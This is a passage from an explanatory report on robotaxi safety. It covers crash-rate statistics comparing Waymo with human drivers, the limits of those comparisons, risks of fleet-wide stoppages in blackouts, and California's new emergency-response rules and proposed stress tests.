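Simulation can get around this if engineers know how often a situation arises. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens once in 100,000 miles and the software fails in 200 of 10,000 simulated cases, or 2 per cent. The failure rate on the road should be 0.02 ÷ 100,000, or one in five million miles. A fleet would have to drive about a billion miles to observe 200 such failures. But the estimate depends on the accuracy of both the simulation and the assumed frequency, and engineers can't supply a frequency for a combination that nobody has thought of.

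### Why the rule of three fails for clustered events

The rule treats every mile as an independent chance of failure, but in a blackout, hundreds of vehicles face the same problem at once, so their miles are far from independent.

If dangerous stops come in clusters of m vehicles, the number of clusters expected in n miles is λn/m. The chance of seeing no stops is then e^(−λn/m), and the limit becomes

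λ ≤ 3m/n

Suppose a fleet drives 50 million miles in a quarter without one dangerous stop. If stops are independent, the operator can expect at most about three in the next quarter. If they come in clusters of 500, the same clean record is compatible with an average of 1,500. The operator can't correct for this without knowing the cluster size, and it may have no idea of that size until the first cluster occurs.

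Miles driven on ordinary evenings also give little information about how a fleet will handle a blackout. The relevant count is the number of blackouts it has been through. If it has handled three without trouble, its chance of failing in the next could still be as high as 63 per cent (1 − 0.05^(1/3), at 95 per cent confidence), even if the next is similar to those three. Waymo had driven well over 100 million driverless miles before December 2025, and its checks at dark signals had worked in smaller outages.

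### The newest comparison with human drivers

Injury crashes are common enough for a fleet's mileage to give a useful estimate of their rate. Waymo compares its record through June 2026 with human driving in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires of every operator. The human benchmark uses mileage and police-reported crashes for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its vehicles drive most, because denser areas tend to have more crashes.

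| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

Waymo plots its intervals as error bars. The intervals in the table are calculated from Waymo's totals, which imply about 3 serious crashes, 183 crashes with any injury and 80 with an airbag deployment. The human rate is taken as exact, which makes little difference because the human mileage is so large.

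The comparison counts every crash in which the Waymo was struck or struck something, whoever was at fault, except when it was legally parked. The largest reduction in number was at junctions, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes against 404 expected from human drivers. Waymo had 7 pedestrian injury crashes against 93 expected. Front-to-rear injury crashes were only about half the expected number, at 88 against 169, and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. They include crashes where another driver ran into the back of a Waymo.

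Waymo's researchers published the methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. But the company chose which outcomes to measure and built the benchmark, so an outside study is valuable.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published a comparison of Waymo and human crash rates in July 2026. It covered July 2021 to December 2024 and included only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is 68 per cent lower, with a range of about 60 to 76 per cent from chance variation in the 64 crashes alone.

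Both studies found that Waymo crashes less, but they rank the cities differently. Streetsblog (2026) reports that IIHS found a reduction of 35 per cent in San Francisco and 76 per cent in Phoenix. In Waymo's injury comparison, San Francisco has the largest reduction of the five areas, at 90 per cent. The studies measure different outcomes over different periods, and Streetsblog notes that inconsistent police reporting may have affected the IIHS result. Waymo's injury rate is similar in both cities, but San Francisco's human benchmark is more than three times Phoenix's, so the size of the reduction depends heavily on the benchmark.

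### Criticisms and replies

Many crashes by human drivers are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises its human benchmark for crashes with any reported injury, using a national estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. That estimate may be wrong for particular cities, but without the adjustment the reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

A more serious objection is that a robotaxi with nobody inside can't injure its own occupants, which lowers its injury count without making it a better driver. Jang (2026) measured this effect in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a single-author preprint, using crashes that met a severity threshold. Someone was hurt in 28 per cent of the crashes involving driverless vehicles, compared with 66 per cent of comparable human-driver crashes. When the driverless vehicle carried a passenger, the share was 44 per cent. Empty vehicles therefore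 explained about 42 per cent of the gap.

This calculation concerns how severe a crash is once it happens, so it does not mean that Waymo's 82 per cent reduction is overstated by 42 per cent. Waymo replies that its injury count includes people outside the vehicle, and that airbags deploy even in empty vehicles. Since the reduction in crashes that deploy an airbag is also 82 per cent, empty vehicles are unlikely to account for most of the benefit.

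Operators also write the crash descriptions that researchers rely on. Jang used a language model to judge from these descriptions whether a crash was serious enough to report to the police. The model classified 46 per cent of the crashes that had a police agency listed in a separate field as not serious enough, because their descriptions mentioned nothing that would have qualified them. IIHS also classified crashes from operators' descriptions, so its count for Waymo may be too low. But even if the true number were twice as high, Waymo's rate would be 37 per cent below that of human drivers.

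Other critics think the average human driver is the wrong standard, since that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Streetsblog called the human bar "way too low" in a headline. Waymo answers that its comparison measures the change from current conditions, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re, partly tests a stricter standard by comparing Waymo with drivers of recent models, which have better safety features. Waymo had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than those drivers and 92 per cent fewer than all drivers, so limiting the comparison to newer cars made little difference.

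Professional drivers would be another demanding benchmark. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared robotaxis with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, but Waymo had reported only about one million driverless pilot miles there at the time. Waymo says no public records are yet good enough to repeat this comparison across a wide range of crash outcomes.

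The results also apply only to the kind of driving that produced them. Analysts have objected that the vehicles drive only on pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026). Waymo's comparison excludes freeways because the company has few freeway miles, so it can't show how safe the vehicles were on freeways, where California banned them in November. The comparison also includes little or no driving in snow.

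There is strong evidence that Waymo's vehicles have had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the surface streets they serve. This evidence does not cover Tesla or Zoox. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo because the other companies' mileage was not available.

### What crash rates leave out

Eric Teoh, who wrote the IIHS study, called crash rates "a really important" measure but added that there are many ways to measure safety, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Several failures that worry cities hardly affect the crash rate.

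The crash record includes a robotaxi that stops in a live lane only if it is then involved in a collision. In certain kinds of crash, driverless vehicles are unusually likely to be stationary. Jang found that they were stationary at impact in 65 per cent of sideswipes between vehicles heading the same way, compared with 6 per cent for human-driven vehicles. The crash type alone doesn't show whether a vehicle had stopped sensibly to avoid a worse crash or was standing where no driver would expect it.

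Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, which keeps the comparison fair because police records exclude untouched vehicles too. But if a driver swerves around a stalled Waymo and hits a cyclist, the crash does not count against Waymo in these figures, even if the company has to report it to NHTSA.

Crash data also omit traffic violations that don't cause a collision. Waymo reported no collisions from its school bus fault or the Route 101 incidents, so neither raised its crash rate. The rate also doesn't reflect the delay to an ambulance held up by a stopped Waymo during the San Francisco blackout. Any harm to the patient from that delay would appear in medical records, if anywhere.

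Tow records are a poor substitute for data on stoppages. In Jang's full set of federal crash reports, only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other party's vehicle in 159. Operators also tow vehicles that can't resume automated driving after a light knock, so heavier damage probably doesn't explain the difference. Counting tows would therefore exaggerate the severity of robotaxi crashes and would still miss every stoppage without a crash.

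A fleet can have a low crash rate and still carry a serious risk of clustered failure. Suppose one fault a year halts every robotaxi in a city for an hour. If nobody runs into the stopped cars, the fleet's crash rate does not change, even if fire engines can't get through. Waymo's estimate that its vehicles have avoided 841 injury crashes would be no less valid, but it would not include the harm from the blocked streets.

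Some events have also never happened to a fleet of today's size. San Francisco, for example, has not had a major earthquake since robotaxis arrived. Such an earthquake could cut power, overload the mobile network, damage roads and fill the streets with emergency vehicles, all within minutes. Engineers can simulate some of these effects, but no crash record yet includes a major earthquake.

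## Staffing, geofences and legal duties for fleet-wide stoppages

An earthquake could cause several of a fleet's shared failures at once. Operators and regulators can limit how many robotaxis stop together and how long they block the road.

### Staged software releases

Engineers can limit the damage from a bad update by installing it on a small part of the fleet first. If those vehicles have trouble, the engineers restore the previous version (a rollback). This helps with faults in shared software, but not with a power cut or a failed server.

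Suppose an operator of Waymo's size installs a software release on 5 per cent of its vehicles for a week. If the whole fleet drives 550,000 miles a day, the test group would drive about 190,000 miles that week. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 miles would have an 85 per cent chance of appearing at least once. A fault that occurs once in a million miles would have about an 18 per cent chance, and engineers would still have to notice it.

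Waymo gradually released the software that contained its school bus fault, but engineers identified the fault only after the software had reached most of the fleet. Staging also delays repairs, because vehicles keep the old fault until they receive the update. Operators publish little about their staging or rollbacks, so outsiders can't judge how well either works.

### Reserve staff and triage

Having extra remote staff in reserve helps when many vehicles request confirmation at once. But doubling Waymo's 70 posts would take nearly 300 more people, most of whom would be idle on an ordinary day. On-call staff would cost less but might log on only after the queue had formed.

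California state senator Dave Cortese has proposed limiting how many vehicles one remote operator can monitor at a time, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. Regulators could easily check this ratio, but it ties staffing to fleet size, and the queue during the blackout grew because an unusually large share of the fleet needed answers at once. The law would also have to define "monitor" carefully, because Waymo's agents answer requests from any vehicle instead of watching particular ones. Limiting how long vehicles can wait for an answer during a surge would address the problem more directly.

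Triage can shorten a jam without extra staff. Smith points out that some vehicles may have to move before others can, and that a system that treats every vehicle separately may overlook this. Suppose 300 robotaxis are standing in 30 queues of ten, and only the front vehicle in each queue needs an answer. Agents giving ten answers a minute would release every queue in three minutes if they started with the front vehicles, but the last queue would wait about 29 minutes if they answered all 300 in random order.

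The front vehicle usually sends its request first, so even a first-come system should do better than random order. That system would do badly if the front vehicle had to resend its request and went to the back of the line. Waymo has introduced a form of triage since the blackout but has not released figures on its effect.

### Driving without a connection

A vehicle that can park by itself is the best protection against a lost connection or failed server. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's regulation for commercial service, requires driverless operators to monitor their vehicles over a redundant communications network. Operators must also describe what a vehicle does if the link fails or weakens, and how it comes to a controlled stop after a system failure, away from active lanes "to the extent practicable".

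Two mobile networks can still fail together if they share a mast or a power supply. Onboard fallback avoids this problem, but it takes engineering work and requires kerb space, which a hundred vehicles looking for parking could quickly fill.

Cruise's 2022 stoppages are the best evidence of what happens when robotaxis lose their connection and have a poor fallback. Waymo says its vehicles can pull over without a connection, but it has not published a test in which a whole local fleet loses contact at once.

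### Fewer vehicles in one district

Withdrawing vehicles early means fewer are caught in a storm, blackout or crowd. Waymo did this before the San Francisco flood of November 2026. But the operator loses rides, and vehicles that all leave at once add to traffic. Setting a trigger in advance would prevent a long debate in the control room. For example, the operator could stop accepting rides in a district whenever vehicles there wait more than two minutes for an answer.

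A permanent cap would also make robotaxis less likely to trap one another. In the earlier model of blocked streets, halving the fleet could reduce the average number of stops per initial stop from five to about 1.7. Initial stops would also halve, so total stops would fall by about five-sixths. Nobody has published measurements from a real fleet showing whether the effect is this large.

Koopman and Cummings both want operators to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, Cyprus Mail reports. California's deployment rules require an operator to amend its permit before it adds a new area, road type, vehicle model or set of hours, but not before it expands its fleet. The DMV can reduce the number of vehicles in an area after a problem appears. It also has legal authority to regulate total numbers in advance, so it could adopt the Koopman and Cummings proposal without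 a new statute.

### California's emergency duties

California's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) set the main duties, and the DMV added detail in regulations it adopted on 28 April 2026.

| Duty of the operator | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first responders who phone the emergency line | 30 seconds | 1 July 2026 |
| Answer first responders who use a vehicle's voice link | 30 seconds | 1 July 2026 |
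| Direct the fleet to leave or avoid an emergency area | 2 minutes after the message | 1 July 2026 |
| Send the DMV any police notice of noncompliance | 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority | 1 July 2026 |
| Report immobilised vehicles to the DMV | Every quarter | First full quarter after the rules took effect, probably July to September 2026 |

Meeting the 30-second limit on the phone line should be cheap. During the blackout, city dispatchers spent 156 minutes on calls to Waymo over about five hours, equivalent to keeping one line busy about half the time. If similar calls arrived at random, a standard queueing formula suggests that three dedicated agents could answer nearly 99 per cent within 30 seconds. If calls were three times as frequent, five agents could answer about 98 per cent within that limit. Calls from fire crews and other cities would add to the load, but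 a company with thousands of vehicles can afford a few more agents.

A quick answer doesn't guarantee that the vehicle will move. The statute requires the remote operator to be able to immobilise the vehicle, let an official move it "or" move it as the official directs. Because of the "or", an operator might argue that being able to immobilise the vehicle is enough, but that wouldn't help when a robotaxi is already blocking an ambulance.

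A company also has a strong incentive to comply, because the DMV may not renew or reinstate its permit, or approve a larger operational design domain, unless the company certifies that it meets the phone, voice-link and override duties.

### Geofences around emergencies

An emergency geofence keeps additional vehicles from entering a fire scene or flooded district. Dispatchers, police officers and other first responders can issue one, and the message must include an initial duration. Most geofences would close a few streets for a few hours, so they would disrupt the operator little. Before the law took effect, San Francisco's emergency and fire departments had asked Waymo to connect their "avoid the area" notices to its software. KQED reports that the company would not commit to doing so at the March hearing.

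The company must send the order within two minutes, but there is no deadline for the vehicles to leave. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), vehicles already inside the geofenced area must exit, and violations can lead to permit restrictions or suspension. But a robotaxi boxed in by traffic can't exit, and one without a connection won't receive the order.

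The law also defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence", which excludes a scheduled fireworks display. San Francisco's jam on 4 July 2026 came three days after the duty took effect. A geofence was in place that evening, but public accounts do not show whether officials had issued a formal emergency message or whether Waymo had agreed to the boundary beforehand. For planned events, cities still depend on the operator's cooperation or on separate road-closure rules.

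### Controls for first responders

If a vehicle has an override system that lets someone on the spot move it, the company must give police and firefighters access in an emergency and train them to use it. An override helps after almost any failure, provided the vehicle still has power and room to move. The law does not require every vehicle to have one, so responders may have to rely on remote staff to move a vehicle that has neither an override nor a steering wheel.

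The main harm is the loss of responders' time. A Waymo spokesperson said that responders had asked to be able to move vehicles and that the company does "not seek to make it the default" (Futurism, *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*). When Waymo told the March hearing that it had helped train 1,000 San Francisco responders, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected that the company was training them to do its roadside work. Both points are reasonable. A firefighter should be able to clear a street within a minute, but the operator should record each time this happens and pay for enough roadside staff to make it rare.

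### Notices, fines and compliance

Until July 2026, California police could ticket only a licensed person for a moving violation, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026). An officer can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the company, and the DMV reviews the incident. The statute sets no fine for the notice and does not treat it as proof that the vehicle is unsafe.

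In ABC7 San Francisco's *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Koopman says that even a fine of several hundred dollars "doesn't mean much to a big company", and that what matters is what happens after the ticket. A count of notices could help the DMV detect a pattern, but if one server fault stopped a hundred vehicles, issuing a notice for each would be a clumsy response.

California has since decided to fine companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). Most of the delays described earlier would not lead to a fine, including the four-minute detour on Julian Avenue and the two-minute delay in Austin. A much shorter limit would suit medical emergencies better.

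There are apparently no public figures yet on notices, hotline answer times or geofence violations since July. Before the duty took effect, officials told NHTSA that reaching a person at Waymo had taken up to three minutes in some incidents, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*. The quarterly reports on immobilised vehicles could fill part of the gap, but the reporting rule does not require the DMV to publish them.

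The clearest use of the DMV's new powers is the freeway restriction of 11 November 2026, which came after Waymo vehicles entered work zones. The DMV has shown that it will restrict a fleet for unsafe driving, but it has not yet taken a comparable public step over a mass stoppage.

### Federal rules and China's approach

The US government relies mainly on vehicle standards, crash reports and recalls, which are poorly suited to a fleet that stops without crashing. NHTSA's July 2026 warning to robotaxi companies was weaker than a rule with a fixed answer time. The agency told them to keep their vehicles from blocking first responders and wanted changes by the end of the month, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026).

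Later that month, Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. Its supporters say it would create national standards to keep autonomous vehicles from impeding emergency operations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

Federal law could also override some of California's rules. The legal blog Inside Global Tech notes this risk for equipment requirements such as the two-way voice device, which may intrude on NHTSA's authority. Rules about how quickly staff answer a phone probably face less risk, because they govern the company's operations rather than the vehicle's design.

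China's new mandatory standard comes closer than California's rules to addressing fleet-wide failure directly. California asks the operator to describe its plan for a lost link, whereas the Chinese draft required the vehicle itself to respond reasonably. Regulators would still have to decide whether stopping in a fast lane is reasonable.

### Unknown situations in safety standards

California also requires a safety case that covers the "safety of the intended function". That clause doesn't name a standard, but the usual one is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system that works as designed but misreads a flooded road.

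ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios, then search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They must keep watching for new hazards after release. The method centres on how a vehicle behaves, so a developer could rate a vehicle's response to a dark traffic signal as safe and never consider what happens when hundreds of vehicles request confirmation at once.

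Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products. It addresses common causes of failure more directly, requiring the developer to argue, with evidence, that backup parts won't fail for the same reason as the parts they protect. The developer must also collect data in service that could prove its assumptions wrong. For a robotaxi fleet, this should lead an assessor to ask whether remote assistance depends on the network whose failure it is supposed to cover. The standard has no numerical pass mark, so a good result depends heavily on who reviews the argument.

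### Whether limits on service cost lives

Developers argue that robotaxis crash less than human drivers and that restricting them therefore puts more people at risk. Potter notes that Waymo has relied on its safety record in earlier disputes. The argument has merit, but its strength depends on how long a restriction lasts.

Waymo's own comparison implies that its vehicles have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. Suppose its 1,200 vehicles around San Francisco stop for five hours and human drivers cover the same miles. At the fleet's average mileage, nine such suspensions would cause about one extra injury crash. Keeping half of those vehicles off the road all year would cause more than 90 extra injury crashes.

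Both figures are probably too high, because some robotaxi miles are empty and some riders would otherwise take a bus or walk. Even so, the argument is much stronger against a permanent cap than against withdrawing vehicles for an afternoon. Neither figure includes harm from delayed ambulances, so a regulator would have to weigh that separately.

Cities want more authority over robotaxis because their crews deal with the stopped vehicles. ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reports that a San Francisco supervisor sought local fines in July for vehicles that interfere with emergency operations. Trevellyan's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026) reports a similar push in San Diego in September. State agencies hold most of the authority, and different driving rules in every city would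 be hard to manage. But local officials know which streets a fire engine needs, so the state could let them control emergency routes and event closures while it continues to regulate vehicle safety.

### A blackout and network stress test

After the San Francisco blackout, Koopman said regulators should require "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly". Cummings wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and make sure backup staff are available. Smith and fellow legal scholar Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and retrieval crews, and streets blocked by the robotaxis. San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA, says it is working with a neighbouring county on shared protocols under a federal grant.

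A stress test could measure these demands. Testers would simulate a rainy evening with all traffic signals out in a third of a city. The simulated vehicles would run the operator's current software and send their requests to real agents working an ordinary shift, who would not be warned. Enough other agents would have to remain free to help the real fleet.

Next, the testers would delay the vehicles' messages, disable one mobile network and finally cut all contact for 20 minutes, about as long as Cruise lost contact with its fleet in May 2022. A smaller exercise on closed streets would test what can't be simulated, such as whether a firefighter can reach an agent and move a vehicle by hand.

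| What to record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Requests per minute and the longest wait for an answer | Whether staff and triage can handle the surge |
| Vehicles stopped in live lanes, and their total minutes there | How badly the fleet blocks traffic |
| Share of vehicles that park safely without a connection | Whether the local fallback works |
| Time from a geofence message until the last vehicle leaves | Whether the order clears the area |
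| Time from a responder's call until the vehicle moves | Whether a fast answer leads to a clear street |
| Unsafe crossings at dark junctions | Whether the fleet keeps moving by taking risks |

An independent body should set the pass marks before the test, because an operator that set its own could choose them to fit its results. The body should also vary the district and the order of failures, so that engineers can't tune the software to one scenario. Even a good result wouldn't show how the fleet would cope with damaged roads and frightened drivers in an earthquake. A pass with 4,000 vehicles would also be weak evidence about how the 20,000 that Waymo plans to have by the end of 2027 would perform, so the operator would need to repeat the test as its fleet grew.
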